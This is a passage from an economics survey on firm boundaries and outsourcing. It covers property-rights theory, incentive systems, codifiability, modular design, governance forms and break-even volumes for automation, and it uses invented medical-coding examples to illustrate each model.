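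"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" gives the example of a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon, who is the only possible customer. The chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100 to himself, and the tycoon would value it at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both of them. An equal three-way split would give him 80, less than his cost, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, because another skipper is easy to find. An equal split then gives him 120, so he learns.

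The chef would also learn if he owned the yacht. But if the skipper can make a similar investment, by studying the local islands to plan better trips, then only the tycoon's ownership gets both the chef and the skipper to invest, although the tycoon invests nothing. Hart and Moore conclude that an asset should belong to anyone who is indispensable to it, even if that person has no investment to make. They also find that assets that are useless apart should have one owner, and that unconnected assets should have separate owners.

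These rules suggest that a hospital and its coding company should often divide the assets between them. The hospital should own the software link between the coding company and its record system, even if the coding company runs it every day, because the link is useless without that hospital. The coding company should own a general coding tool that serves 40 hospitals, because no single hospital is indispensable to the tool and the company's effort to improve it probably matters most. A hospital that buys coding as a service but keeps ownership of the link follows both rules.

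Owning more assets does not always improve incentives, though. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, mention extensions of the model in which it is best to take assets away from someone, for instance to discourage rent-seeking. A coding company that owns its tool might spend months adapting it for a rival hospital it doesn't want to serve. The work would produce nothing except a better fallback, which the company could use to get better terms from its present client.

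### Evidence from insurance and shoes

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to American insurance agents, with the list of policyholders as the asset. An independent agent who owns the list can move clients to another insurer, but an agent whose company owns the list cannot.

An agent who chooses a policy carefully and handles claims quickly makes the client more likely to renew. The insurer cannot verify this effort, so it has to reward the agent through commissions on renewals. But an insurer that owns the client list can later raise its prices or cut its service, and the agent then loses the client and the commission. Agents should therefore own the list where renewals depend heavily on their effort.

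In the data Grossman and Hart collected from the 1970s and 1980s, agents who owned their client lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance, where customers are less likely to switch. The pattern was similar within life insurance, where about 46% of agents said they frequently used brokerage companies (insurers that sell through independent agents) for term policies, which expire after a few years, compared with 19% for whole-life policies.

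These figures fit the theory, but Grossman and Hart chose the industry and already knew its institutions. Marvel argued instead that insurers insist on exclusive agents when the insurer pays for the advertising that brings in customers. Grossman and Hart reply that this doesn't explain why life insurance relies so much more on exclusive agents.

*Outsourcing when Investments are Specific and Complementary* (Lileeva and Van Biesebroeck, 2008) describes a sharper test, Woodruff's 2002 study of Mexican shoemakers and shoe retailers, where the two theories make different predictions. Integration was more common where greater variety and better materials put more of the producer's investment at risk, and less common where faster changes in fashion made the retailer's knowledge of customers more important. The transaction-cost theory would predict more integration in both cases. The property-rights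 theory can explain the difference if the only realistic form of integration is for the producer to own the shops, since the retailers were much smaller. Hart and Holmstrom cite Woodruff's study, along with Baker and Hubbard's work on trucking, as support for the property-rights theory.

### Evidence from British and Canadian manufacturing

Acemoglu, Griffith and colleagues (2010), in *Vertical Integration and Technology*, looked for the same pattern across all of British manufacturing from 1996 to 2001. They measured how much each industry's investment mattered by its spending on research and development (R&D) as a share of value added. If a producer's realistic choice is to own its supplier or buy from an independent one, R&D in the producer's industry should encourage integration and R&D in the supplier's industry should discourage it. Both effects should be stronger when the input makes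 up a large part of the producer's costs.

They counted a firm as integrated with a supplying industry if it owned a plant in that industry, which was true of less than 1% of the possible pairings. All three predictions held. The results were similar when they measured physical investment instead of R&D, and when they used the R&D intensity of the same industries in the United States to reduce the risk that integration was driving the R&D. When they compared supplying industries within the same firm, the producer's R&D was no longer statistically significant by itself, but the supplier's R&D and the interactions with the cost share were.

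Opposite signs are hard to explain if specificity always favours integration, but they are still correlations, as Acemoglu and colleagues say. The British data also don't show whether a plant buys from its sister plant, or who controls the decisions that matter. The measures describe whole industries, and a pharmaceutical company may spend heavily on R&D without investing anything in its relationship with the firm that makes its bottles.

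Lileeva and Van Biesebroeck had more detailed data on large Canadian manufacturers in 1988 and 1996. The data listed the commodities each plant used and produced, so they could check whether a firm made an input that one of its own plants needed. They also had five measures of investment: R&D intensity, capital per worker, use of advanced technology, frequency of innovation and the importance of human capital.

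Their model allows for complementarities, which means that one side's investment is worth more when the other side also invests. They write the joint value as

**α<sub>B</sub>x<sub>B</sub> + α<sub>S</sub>x<sub>S</sub> + ρx<sub>B</sub>x<sub>S</sub>**

Here x<sub>B</sub> and x<sub>S</sub> are the buyer's and supplier's investments, α<sub>B</sub> and α<sub>S</sub> measure their direct value, and ρ measures the complementarity between them. If ρ is zero or small, a large difference between α<sub>B</sub> and α<sub>S</sub> should lead to integration, with the side whose investment matters more as the owner, and similar values should lead to outsourcing. If ρ is large, outsourcing may be better even when one side's investment has no direct value, because an owner who discourages the other side's investment also reduces the return on its own investment.

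The Canadian data supported the prediction about unequal investments, but only for transactions with low complementarities. Lileeva and Van Biesebroeck measured complementarities by how much the producer's main product and the input used the same materials. The support was stronger where investments were more specific and harder for the other side to appropriate. They also found that specificity in general made outsourcing less likely, as transaction-cost theory also predicts, and that complementarities did the same.

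This limits how far the theory applies to office work. The worked example has no complementarity, because each side's effort adds the same amount whatever the other side does. Real medical coding probably does, because clear notes are more useful to a well-trained coder, and even a well-trained coder can do little with notes that leave out the diagnosis. The Canadian results therefore offer little support for using the simple theory to predict who should own the coding tool.

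Another problem is that the theory rules out little without added restrictions. Lileeva and Van Biesebroeck report Whinston's finding that any outcome is possible if each side's investment can affect the other side's fallback as well as its own. To get clear predictions, they had to restrict these effects, as did Acemoglu and colleagues. A failed prediction may therefore count against the restrictions rather than the theory, and a successful one supports a particular version of the theory.

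### Balanced incentives and the missing owner

In *The Firm as an Incentive System* (1994), Holmström and Milgrom treat ownership as one of several incentives that have to fit together. Most jobs include some tasks that are easy to measure and others that are not. If a hospital pays an outside coder for each record, the coder will work quickly and may neglect accuracy. The hospital may do better to pay a flat salary, own the equipment and restrict what the coder can do on the side. Each of these choices weakens the coder's incentive to concentrate on one task, which leaves more attention for tasks that are hard to measure. An independent contractor instead has strong pay incentives, its own equipment and freedom to work for others.

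Research into how electronics companies sell their products found that companies were more likely to use their own sales staff when a salesperson's performance was hard to measure.

On this view, the auditing tool moves the work out of the hospital. Once the hospital can measure accuracy, it can pay for both speed and accuracy, so it can safely use an outside contractor with strong incentives. In the worked example, by contrast, making the supplier's effort contractible brings the work in. The theories disagree because ownership has a different function in each. In the property-rights theory, ownership makes up for a contract that cannot reward effort, so a better contract reduces the supplier's need to own anything. For Holmström and Milgrom, ownership is a strong incentive that is safe only when the other incentives are also strong. In their theory, a tool that measures only speed, which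 the hospital could already count, would not help much.

Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, also made the more basic objection that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The "buyer" in the model is a person who invests more because he or she owns the tool. At a real hospital, a corporation owns the tool. Neither the manager who persuades the surgeons to write clearer notes nor the surgeons themselves own any of it. Employees rarely own the equipment they use, whereas if ownership were mainly a way of motivating individuals, firms would give individual assets to the people whose effort mattered most.

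Lileeva and Van Biesebroeck accept that the theory leads to implausible predictions if read literally, but still find it useful for showing how the right to leave with an asset works as an incentive. Holmström argues instead that a firm that owns many assets can set the rules for everyone who works with them. It can decide how to pay people and what outside work to allow, and adjust these rules together. These people can still leave, and he thought this threat disciplined the firm's managers and helped explain why one firm does not own everything.

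## How written specifications lower the cost of buying from outsiders

In the property-rights theory, a contract that covers more of a supplier's work can bring that work back into the firm. In the 1980s, researchers in information systems reached the opposite prediction with a simpler argument. They asked what it costs a buyer to find sellers, tell them what it wants and check what arrives, and left aside whose investment mattered most. If computers lower these costs, outsiders should get more of the work.

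### Products that are easy to describe

Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, compare two ways of coordinating successive steps of production. In a market, the buyer chooses among many sellers. In a hierarchy, managers direct the flow of goods and the buyer has only one supplier. Markets usually have lower production costs, because many buyers share the same plant, but they have higher coordination costs, because the buyer has to learn about the sellers and guard against being cheated. Coordination costs are highest for products that are customised for one buyer or hard to describe.

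Computers reduce the cost of handling information in both arrangements. Malone and colleagues still predicted an overall shift towards markets, which became the thesis of a fuller article in 1987, because coordination is where markets are at a disadvantage. A made-up example shows the logic. Suppose computers halve every coordination cost:

| | Production | Coordination before | Total before | Coordination after | Total after |
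|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market** | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| **Hierarchy** | 24 | 4 | 28 | 2 | 26 |

The hierarchy was cheaper by 2, and now the market is cheaper by 1. This reversal depends on computers cutting both costs in the same proportion. If they instead cut each cost by 2, the hierarchy would still be cheaper by 2.

Malone and colleagues also expected technology to weaken the two causes of high coordination costs. Flexible machinery makes products cheaper to customise, and electronic links make complicated descriptions cheaper to send. Where products remained customised and complex, they expected "electronic hierarchies", such as a design database that engineers share with a factory.

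Their main example was airline tickets. After computerised reservation systems arrived, the share of bookings made through travel agents instead of the airlines' own sales departments doubled from 35% to 70%. They predicted a similar change at American Hospital Supply, a distributor that had gained market share by connecting its customers to an electronic ordering system. Most of its medical products were standard and easy to describe, so they thought its system, or a competitor's, would eventually offer products from many suppliers.

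This is not quite a prediction about firm boundaries, because their hierarchies sometimes include legally separate firms, as long as the buyer has only one supplier. A hospital that switches from buying all its gloves from one company to using an online catalogue with 20 sellers has moved from a hierarchy to a market, but it has not outsourced anything.

*Electronic Markets Hypothesis Redux*, a review written almost 20 years later, found that the prediction had held up well for consumer products, but that trade between businesses had moved to electronic markets more slowly than expected. One reason the review gives is that firms now want quality, flexibility and responsiveness from their suppliers, which are harder to write into a contract than price, volume or delivery date. The success with consumers is also little evidence about make-or-buy decisions, because hardly any consumers could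 provide their own mortgage or airline seat instead of buying one.

### Modular design and thick markets

Work is easier to describe to an outsider if few of its details depend on the rest of the business. Langlois (2002), in *The Vanishing Hand*, uses Herbert Simon's idea of a decomposable system, which consists of modules. Most interactions take place inside a module, and formal interfaces govern the few that pass between modules. Changing or replacing one module therefore does not endanger the whole.

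Buying is cheapest at points in the process where little passes between the two sides. Medical coding is close to being a module if coders receive finished records and send back codes. It is much less modular if coders join ward rounds and ask doctors to correct their notes while the patient is still in the hospital. Coders and doctors then exchange information all day, and a contract would have to define, count and price each exchange.

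A firm can own all of its modules, however, so modularity permits outsourcing without causing it. Langlois explains when firms actually split up in a reply to the business historian Alfred Chandler, who had argued that in the late nineteenth century the "visible hand" of managers replaced markets in coordinating large-scale industry. Langlois accepts this history but thinks the arrangement was temporary. The new factories needed a fast and steady flow of materials, which the markets of the time could not provide. He calls the resulting expense a dynamic transaction cost, because it exists only until markets catch up with the technology. As markets grew and institutions that supported trade developed, it became profitable to delegate more activities to specialists.

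Langlois (2012) argues in *Vertical (Dis)integration and Technological Change* that technological change leads to integration when markets are thin and their supporting institutions are weak, and to disintegration when markets are thick and those institutions are well developed. The same invention could therefore have opposite effects in different places or decades.

The rule also allows for a return to vertical integration. In the 1980s, when other industries were breaking up, Nicolas Hayek combined fragments of the Swiss watch industry into a vertically integrated company. Japanese electronic movements had made Swiss skills in mechanical movements obsolete, and he had to reorganise many activities at once. Formal interfaces between specialists help when each can change its own part separately, but they are much less useful when the whole design has to change.

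Langlois cites a study by Bartel, Lach and Sicherman as evidence for his view. They used data on Spanish firms from 1990 to 2002 and measured technological change by the number of US patents granted in each industry. Firms in industries with more patents were more likely to outsource. Their own explanation is that a firm that would use equipment only for its own small volume avoids buying it if it will soon be obsolete.

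But Langlois also questioned this evidence, because industries with many patents may simply be those where more of the knowledge is explicit and therefore easier to write contracts about. If so, the Spanish result is about codifiability and has little to do with the pace of change. He still preferred his original explanation, but patent counts cannot show which explanation is right.

### Five forms of buyer–supplier governance

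In *The Governance of Global Value Chains* (2003, published in a journal in 2005), Gereffi, Humphrey and Sturgeon replace the choice between market and hierarchy with five forms of governance. Which form to expect depends on how complex the transaction is, how well the parties can codify it, and how capable the available suppliers are.

| Form | Complexity | Codifiability | Supplier capability | What the buyer does |
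|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market** | Low | High | High | Compares prices and switches easily |
| **Modular** | High | High | High | Sends a detailed specification and leaves the work to the supplier |
| **Relational** | High | Low | High | Exchanges unwritten knowledge with a supplier over a long period |
| **Captive** | High | High | Low | Instructs and monitors a dependent supplier closely |
| **Hierarchy** | High | Low | Low | Does the work in-house |

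Only the last row is in-house production, and Schmitt and Van Biesebroeck expected car makers to make their own components under that combination.

The table suggests that the effect of better codification depends on how capable suppliers are. If they are weak, codifying complex work changes the expected form from hierarchy to captive. The work leaves the firm, but the buyer still has to supervise it closely, so G stays high. If suppliers are capable, the form changes from relational to modular. The relationship becomes more distant, but the firm's boundary does not move because the work was already outside it. Complex work can also leave the firm without further codification if suppliers become more capable, which changes the form from hierarchy to relational.

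Medical coding could fit several of these rows. A hospital with complete electronic records and several experienced coding companies to choose from can use the modular form. A cancer centre whose notes make sense only to people who know its treatment protocols may need a relational supplier. An increase in outsourced coding would therefore be weak evidence that coding had become more codifiable, unless the researcher also knew how the suppliers had changed.

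### Closer ties with fewer suppliers

Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1993), in *From Vendors to Partners*, found that firms in many industries were working with fewer suppliers, and found little evidence of a shift towards using more. The opposite might be expected if computers make it cheaper to search for suppliers and coordinate with them.

Clemons, Reddi and Row (1993) offered one explanation in *The Impact of Information Technology on the Organization of Economic Activity*. Close coordination with a supplier used to require investments such as neighbouring plants or specially trained staff, which exposed a firm to hold-up. Firms either bought the supplier or put up with poor coordination. An electronic link is less specific to one relationship and makes the supplier easier to monitor, so firms can coordinate closely without ownership. As each side learns to use the link, the cost per transaction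 falls, which gives them a reason to stay together. Clemons and colleagues therefore predicted a "move to the middle", in which firms outsource more but through long relationships with fewer suppliers.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson reached a similar prediction from the theory of incomplete contracts. Suppose a coding company could spend $40,000 learning how a hospital's surgeons write their notes, which would save the hospital $100,000. No contract can specify this effort. If the two sides later split the saving equally, the company gets $50,000 and the effort is worthwhile. If several other companies are ready to take over the work, the hospital can bargain harder and might leave the company with only $20,000, so the company does not make the effort. A hospital that keeps fewer alternatives can more credibly promise not to take the whole gain. The buyer's lack of other options thus protects the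 supplier, as owning an asset does in the property-rights theory.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson argue that information technology makes suppliers' quality, responsiveness and innovation more important, and that these are hard to specify in a contract. Firms may then choose fewer suppliers, even when searching for suppliers costs almost nothing.

*Information Technology, Contract Completeness, and Buyer-Supplier Relationships* offers a third explanation, which does not depend on relationship-specific costs. When monitoring suppliers becomes cheaper, buyers write more terms into their contracts. A buyer who used to monitor 5 terms at $10 each might now monitor 12 at $6 each. This raises the cost per supplier from $50 to $72, so the buyer uses fewer suppliers.

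The later evidence supports parts of each account. *Information Technology, Repeated Contracts, and the Number of Suppliers* examined the technology purchases of 1,355 firms in 12 countries. Firms that invested more in technology for searching and coordinating used more suppliers, while firms that used technology specific to one vendor used fewer. Dedrick, Xu and Zhu (2008), in *How Does Information Technology Shape Supply-Chain Structure?*, found no overall relationship between electronic purchasing and the number of suppliers among 150 American manufacturers, but found one when they separated the goods by type. These results are all correlations. They also measure the number of suppliers rather than the amount of work outsourced, which can rise even when a firm uses fewer suppliers.

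### Contracts in advance or purchases on the day

Codifiability also affects how firms buy. Levi, Kleindorfer and Wu (2003), in *Codifiability, Relationship-Specific Information Technology Investment, and Optimal Contracting*, define it as the ability to describe a transaction precisely in electronic form, in terms the relevant parties understand. The description has to cover delivery and any other requirements as well as the product, so a product can be easy to codify even when the transaction is not. For example, it is easy to describe a box of surgical gloves but hard to describe a promise to restock each operating theatre before it runs out.

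In their model, a buyer can reserve a supplier's capacity in advance or wait and buy on the spot market (the market for immediate delivery). Goods from the spot market may not fit the buyer's needs exactly, and the buyer pays an adaptation cost, *a*, to make them fit. Poor codifiability raises *a*. On the day, the buyer pays whichever of these is lower:

**contract price or (spot price + *a*)**

Suppose a hospital has paid a fee to reserve coders at $10 a record, and an agency's price each day is equally likely to be $8 or $14. If the agency's coders can start without instruction, *a* is zero. The hospital then uses the agency when it charges $8 and the reserved coders when it charges $14, paying $9 a record on average. If explaining the hospital's conventions to the agency's coders costs $3 a record, using the agency costs at least $11. The hospital then uses its reserved coders every day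 at $10 a record, so the option of using the agency is worth nothing.

Long contracts should therefore be most common where transactions are hard to codify. Levi and colleagues hypothesise that fewer suppliers will offer such contracts when adaptation costs are higher, but they acknowledge that their equations allow an effect in either direction. They also could not derive the greater reliance on contracts analytically, so they defend it with an intuitive argument like the one in the hospital example.

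They support the hypotheses with cases, mostly from the boom and collapse of online business exchanges around 2000. XChem, a large chemical company, bought easily specified equipment as needed from lists of more than five approved suppliers. For purchases that were harder to specify, it tended to sign long contracts with three or fewer suppliers. FreeMarkets, which ran online auctions for well-specified industrial goods among suppliers it had already screened, was growing. Covisint, an exchange set up by car makers, was struggling. Its suppliers complained about vague requirements and about paying for software that the exchange kept changing, with no guarantee of sales.

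Neoforma, the case closest to hospitals, started as an open exchange for medical supplies. It attracted little demand, so it built a private marketplace for Novation, a purchasing group with 400 hospital members. Levi and colleagues conclude that many of these transactions were too hard to codify for an open exchange. Hospitals' loyalty to their purchasing groups may also explain the low demand, and a handful of cases cannot rule out this or other explanations.

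In this model, poor codifiability lengthens a buyer's relationship with an outside supplier. The model can't be used to predict when the buyer would rather do the work itself, because every purchase in it comes from an outside supplier.

### How many contingencies become a few measures

Altindag and colleagues model that second choice. The buyer still buys when p + G < c + K. They assume the task costs the same to perform wherever it is done, so only governance differs. If r is the supplier's price minus that common production cost, the buyer outsources when r + G < K.

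Each activity produces a number of contingencies, *n*, that somebody has to deal with, such as scheduling problems, access to buildings, compliance rules and exceptions. A firm that does the work in-house deals with all of them, while one that outsources it checks only a smaller number of results, *d*. Altindag and colleagues define *d* as the smallest set of verifiable measures that is sufficient to govern the work at arm's length. It depends on two other quantities:

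- *s* is how structured the activity is in this buyer's workflow, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two hospitals can have different values of *s* for the same activity.
- *τ* is the quality of the buyer's tools for governing work, including its record-keeping, monitoring and communication systems.

More structure reduces the number of measures, and so do better tools. The interface cost G is the cost of specifying and checking *d* measures, and better tools also make each one cheaper. The buyer's gain from outsourcing is then

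**S(s, τ) = K(n, τ) − r − G(d, τ)**

As *s* rises, *d* and G fall, so S rises. If S is negative for completely unstructured work and positive for completely structured work, it crosses zero exactly once, at a cutoff *s**. Buyers whose work is more structured than *s** outsource it, and the others keep it in-house.

The amount of information does not have to shrink. A modern record system may log every click a coder makes, while the hospital looks only at an accuracy rate and a turnaround time. Altindag and colleagues call it interface compression when a thinner interface of this kind replaces internal supervision. In their formal model, the term refers to an improvement in tools that reduces G by more than it reduces K. Such an improvement lowers the cutoff, so more work moves to outside suppliers. If the tools reduce K by more, the cutoff rises.

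A separate condition is that structure must lower the external cost by more than it lowers the internal cost. The formal model meets this condition automatically because the internal cost, K, does not depend on structure, *s*. In practice, though, a written procedure also helps a supervisor inside the firm.

### The cutoff for medical coding

Suppose a hospital's coding department has 20 contingencies to deal with. They include missing signatures, ambiguous operation notes, coders on sick leave and new rules from insurers. If the hospital outsources the work, the number of measures it needs is

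**d = 20(1 − 0.75s)**

Completely unstructured coding needs all 20 measures, and completely structured coding needs five. Each measure costs $6,000 a year to specify and check. The coding company charges $30,000 above the cost of production, and governing the work in-house costs $100,000. In thousands of dollars, the hospital should buy when

**30 + 6 × 20(1 − 0.75s) < 100**

With no structure, the left side is 150, so the hospital keeps the work. With complete structure, it falls to 60. The two sides are equal at the cutoff, where *s* is 0.56. In-house governance costs $5,000 per contingency, less than the $6,000 per item for outside measurement. Outsourcing is cheaper overall only when it leaves the hospital with far fewer items to check.

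Suppose new auditing software reduces the cost of a measure to $4,000. The software also helps the hospital supervise its own coders, so the result depends on how much K falls. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical region with 90 hospitals whose values of *s* are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Cost of a measure | Internal governance | Cutoff | Hospitals that buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
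| **Before the software** | 6 | 100 | 0.56 | 40 |
| **Small internal saving** | 4 | 90 | 0.33 | 60 |
| **Large internal saving** | 4 | 60 | 0.83 | 15 |

If in-house coding becomes only slightly cheaper, 20 more hospitals outsource it, but if it becomes much cheaper, 25 of the 40 that originally outsourced bring it back in-house, even though checking outside suppliers also costs less than before.

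The hospital at the original cutoff needs about 11.7 measures to outsource its coding, and the software saves it $2,000 on each, or about $23,300 in total. The cutoff falls if the software saves less than that on internal governance and rises if it saves more. Buyers of less structured work save more because they need more measures. The software saves a buyer $40,000 a year on completely unstructured coding but only $10,000 on completely structured coding.

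The example also shows why the condition about structure is not sufficient. With no structure, outsourcing costs a hospital $50,000 more than doing the work internally, so the hospital gains from outsourcing only if structure lowers the external cost by over $50,000 more than it lowers the internal cost. With the original costs, complete structure saves a buyer $90,000 in interface costs. If it also made internal governance $30,000 cheaper, the cutoff would rise from 0.56 to 0.83. If it made internal governance $40,000 cheaper, no hospital would gain from outsourcing, even though structure would still lower the external cost by more than twice as much as the internal cost.

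Altindag and colleagues extend the model to the number of suppliers in an area. If ward cleaning, which has to be done on site, had the same costs as coding and each contractor could serve five hospitals, the region would have eight contractors before the software, 12 in the second case and three in the last. The model does not predict the number of local suppliers for work that can be done anywhere, as much coding can.

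These figures are invented, and nobody has measured a real cutoff in this way. Altindag and colleagues describe the model as an organising device. Their data compare places with different amounts of routine work and do not show how governance tools changed over time, so they do not test what happens when *τ* improves. The model also leaves out ownership and bargaining, so it would treat a coding company's expensive link to one hospital's record system only as a cheaper measure, not as a source of hold-up.

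It also treats each decision as new, though firms may not. Manning, Massini and colleagues (2012), in *Global Co-Evolution of Firm Boundaries*, studied companies that sourced business services from abroad between the 1980s and 2011, through either their own offices or outside suppliers. In companies with little experience, the choice depended strongly on how standardised the process was and whether suppliers were available. More experienced companies mainly repeated their earlier choice, because they had become good at managing that arrangement. A lower cutoff may therefore most affect hospitals making the decision for the first time.

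### What the measures leave out

Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to outsourcing than it first appears. In *The Vanishing Hand*, Langlois describes skilled people as buffers who turn a complicated situation into something routine that an organisation can use. A professor reduces an essay to a letter grade, and a doctor reduces a set of symptoms to a diagnosis. A medical coder similarly reduces the doctor's notes to a code. A coder who works for an outside supplier only has to deliver that code and doesn't have to pass on the skill used to produce it.

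Buying coding from a supplier is harder when checking a code takes the same skill as choosing it. When experts disagree about how to code an unusual operation, the hospital can still count the records and see how quickly they came back, but those measures would not be enough to govern the work, as *d* is supposed to be. In the model, *s* is therefore lower than one would expect from the length of the coding manual.

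Measures also change how the supplier behaves. If a hospital judges its coding company by how often insurers reject its bills, the company can improve its score by choosing lower-paying codes whenever it is in doubt. This reduces rejections but also lowers the hospital's income. Holmström and Milgrom described this problem in jobs where only some tasks are easy to measure.

Suppose, in the example, that each contingency without its own measure costs the hospital $1,000 a year in neglected work. The cutoff before the software then rises from 0.56 to 0.67. If neglect costs more than about $2,700 per contingency, no hospital should outsource. The most structured work has the fewest measures and so is the most open to neglect, which partly offsets the advantage of a thin interface. The hospital can add measures, but then it loses some of the saving that made outsourcing attractive.

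Finally, a buyer may need to understand work it no longer does. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine makers that bought electronic control systems from outside suppliers but kept employing people who understood the technology. They argued that such firms have to know about more than what they make themselves. The technologies in an engine advance at different speeds, and a change in one part can affect the others in ways that nobody anticipated when writing the specifications. Somebody has to notice this and work out a new specification.

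A hospital faces a milder version of the problem whenever the classification changes or a surgeon introduces a new procedure. If it has to keep $20,000 worth of coding expertise on staff to write specifications and judge disputes, the original cutoff rises from 0.56 to 0.78. This expertise is also hard to maintain, because people who can audit coding have usually done a lot of it. A hospital that outsources all its coding may eventually have to recruit auditors from the companies they will audit.

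## Why a specialist can spread the cost of automation

The model of interface compression leaves out differences in production cost, which can be large for automated work. Much of the cost of a coding system comes before it codes any records, and a company that codes for 20 hospitals can spread this cost over many more records than one hospital can.

### Stigler and the size of the market

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labour. In *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Stigler (1951) saw a puzzle in this. If specialisation lowers the cost per unit as output grows, the biggest firm in each industry should be able to undersell its rivals until it has the whole market, yet many industries are competitive.

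He solved the puzzle by dividing the firm into functions, such as storing materials, processing them, selling the product and giving customers credit. Some functions get cheaper per unit as volume grows, while others get more expensive and stop the firm from growing. The firm would therefore do better to hand the first kind to a specialist that performs them for the whole industry. A small industry may not have enough work to support such a specialist, so its firms have to do everything themselves.

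Stigler concluded that young industries should be vertically integrated, growing ones should break up into specialists, and declining ones should integrate again. His statistical evidence was limited. The share of American multi-plant manufacturers whose plants made products at successive stages of production fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937. But he conceded that integrated firms may still have produced a growing share of output, because multi-plant companies had probably become more important over the period.

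Stigler's historical cases are more persuasive. Cotton mills at first built their machines in their own workshops, and separate machinery firms emerged as the industry grew. In the Birmingham gun trade of the 1860s, a master gun-maker usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent makers and passed them to a long series of craftsmen for assembly. Stigler recommended this example to people who believe that "transactions between firms are expensive and those within firms are free". He also noted that American production methods later revolutionised the trade, which suggested that Birmingham's arrangement had been bad at technical experiments.

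In *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2006) add transaction costs to Stigler's theory by assuming that firms lose part of every input they trade. Specialisation is efficient if this loss is small and the numbers of each kind of specialist are in balance. But a firm that stops making an input depends on others to supply it, so an industry can stay integrated simply because no firm specialises first.

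### The break-even volume

How large does a buyer have to be before it should do the work itself? Suppose it needs *q* units a year. In-house production has a fixed annual cost, F, and costs *c* for each unit, while a supplier charges *p*. In-house production is cheaper when F + *cq* < *pq*, so as long as *p* is greater than *c*, the buyer needs a volume above

**q\* = F / (p − c)**

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) use this formula to study legal services in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. They apply it to one category of recurring work at a time, so a client can bring its routine contracts in-house and still send its lawsuits to a law firm.

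Suppose a coding system costs $1,000,000 a year and cuts the cost of coding a complex record from $50 to $10. A hospital with 5,000 such records would pay $210 a record, $200 for the system and $10 to use it, so it is better off coding by hand. A specialist serving 20 such hospitals has 100,000 records and pays $20 a record, $10 for the system and $10 to use it. If the specialist charges what the work costs, buying is cheaper for the hospital than coding by hand as long as the interface cost is under $30 a record.

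At a price of $20, the break-even volume is 1,000,000 / (20 − 10) = 100,000 records, the same as the specialist's volume. When running costs are equal and the specialist's price equals its cost, a buyer can match that price only by processing as many records as all the specialist's clients combined. An interface cost of $15 a record makes buying more expensive, which lowers the break-even volume to 40,000 records.

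If the system's cost falls to $50,000 a year, the hospital can automate by itself for $20 a record. The specialist's cost is $10.50 a record, so buying is cheaper only if the interface cost is below $9.50. With an interface cost of $15, the break-even volume falls to about 3,200 records, and the hospital is well above it.

The table extends the example to other prices for the system.

| Annual cost of the system | Hospital's cheapest in-house cost per record | Specialist's cost per record | Interface cost below which buying wins |
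|---|---|---|---|
| **$4,000,000** | $50 (by hand) | $50 | $0 |
| **$1,000,000** | $50 (by hand) | $20 | $30 |
| **$200,000** | $50 (by hand or automated) | $12 | $38 |
| **$50,000** | $20 (automated) | $10.50 | $9.50 |
| **$10,000** | $12 (automated) | $10.10 | $1.90 |

Automation favours specialists when its cost is in a middle range. If the system costs more than $200,000 a year, the hospital codes by hand, so a fall in the system's cost helps only the specialist. Below $200,000 the hospital automates too, and each fall in the system's cost saves it 20 times as much per record as it saves the specialist. A hospital with an interface cost of $15 would buy coding from the specialist if the system cost between about $79,000 and $2.5 million a year, and would otherwise do the work itself. As a technology gets cheaper, the same work can therefore move out of the firm and later return.

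Zhang and colleagues define *F* as the annual cost of maintaining the necessary knowledge, oversight and coordination, so a cheaper software licence may hardly reduce it. They also show that when AI changes *F*, *p* and *c*, the break-even volume falls only if *F* falls by a larger percentage than the gap between *p* and *c* does.

Large firms in the EU are more likely than small ones to use business software, which is consistent with large fixed costs. Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* (2026) reports that 89% of large enterprises used software for planning their resources, compared with 41% of small ones. For business-intelligence software, which analyses a company's data, the figures were 69% and 11%. But large firms also have more to plan and analyse, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the gap is due to cost.

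### Machines that soon become obsolete

The fixed cost per year also depends on how long a machine stays useful. Suppose a simpler coding tool costs $200,000 to install, including staff training. If it lasts ten years, it costs the hospital $4 a record and the specialist 20 cents, ignoring interest. If a better tool replaces it after two years, it costs the hospital $20 a record and the specialist $1. Faster progress therefore raises the specialist's cost advantage from $3.80 to $19 a record.

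Bartel, Lach and Sicherman tested this argument in *Technological Change and the Make-or-Buy Decision* (2014), the Spanish study that Langlois cited. Their explanation depends on how quickly an industry's production technology changes, whereas Stigler's depends on how large the industry has become. A working-paper version, *Outsourcing and Technological Change* (2009), sets out a formal model in which a better machine arrives each period with probability λ. A firm that produces in-house pays an unrecoverable (sunk) cost whenever it starts using a new machine. Firms whose sunk cost is below some threshold produce in-house, and the others outsource. A higher λ lowers the threshold, so more firms outsource.

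The model rests on the assumption that suppliers always upgrade. Bartel and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody would develop a specialised machine without expecting enough buyers, and that most of those buyers would be suppliers. They also mention a 1991 model by Lewis and Sappington in which technical progress reduces outsourcing because it shrinks the supplier's cost advantage. The last rows of the table above show how this can happen.

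The data come from an annual survey of about 1,800 Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2002. Firms reported whether they had contracted with others to make custom products, parts or components, not counting purchases of standard parts. On average 43% of firms said they had, but the share was 4% among makers of synthetic fibres and 77% among makers of farm machinery. Among firms that outsourced, this work made up 16% of spending on materials and outside services.

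Bartel and colleagues measured technological change by counting American patents, which Spanish firms' outsourcing decisions are unlikely to affect. A firm's own research spending would be a poor measure, because the same inventive managers might choose both to do research and to outsource. Inventions matter to a buyer if its own industry will use them, whichever industry produced them. Canada's patent office had recorded the industries of origin and use for more than 300,000 patents, and Bartel and colleagues used these records to estimate which industries would use each type of invention. A patent on tuners, for example, had a 53.5% chance of being used by makers of radios and televisions. They then averaged each industry's patent count over the previous three years.

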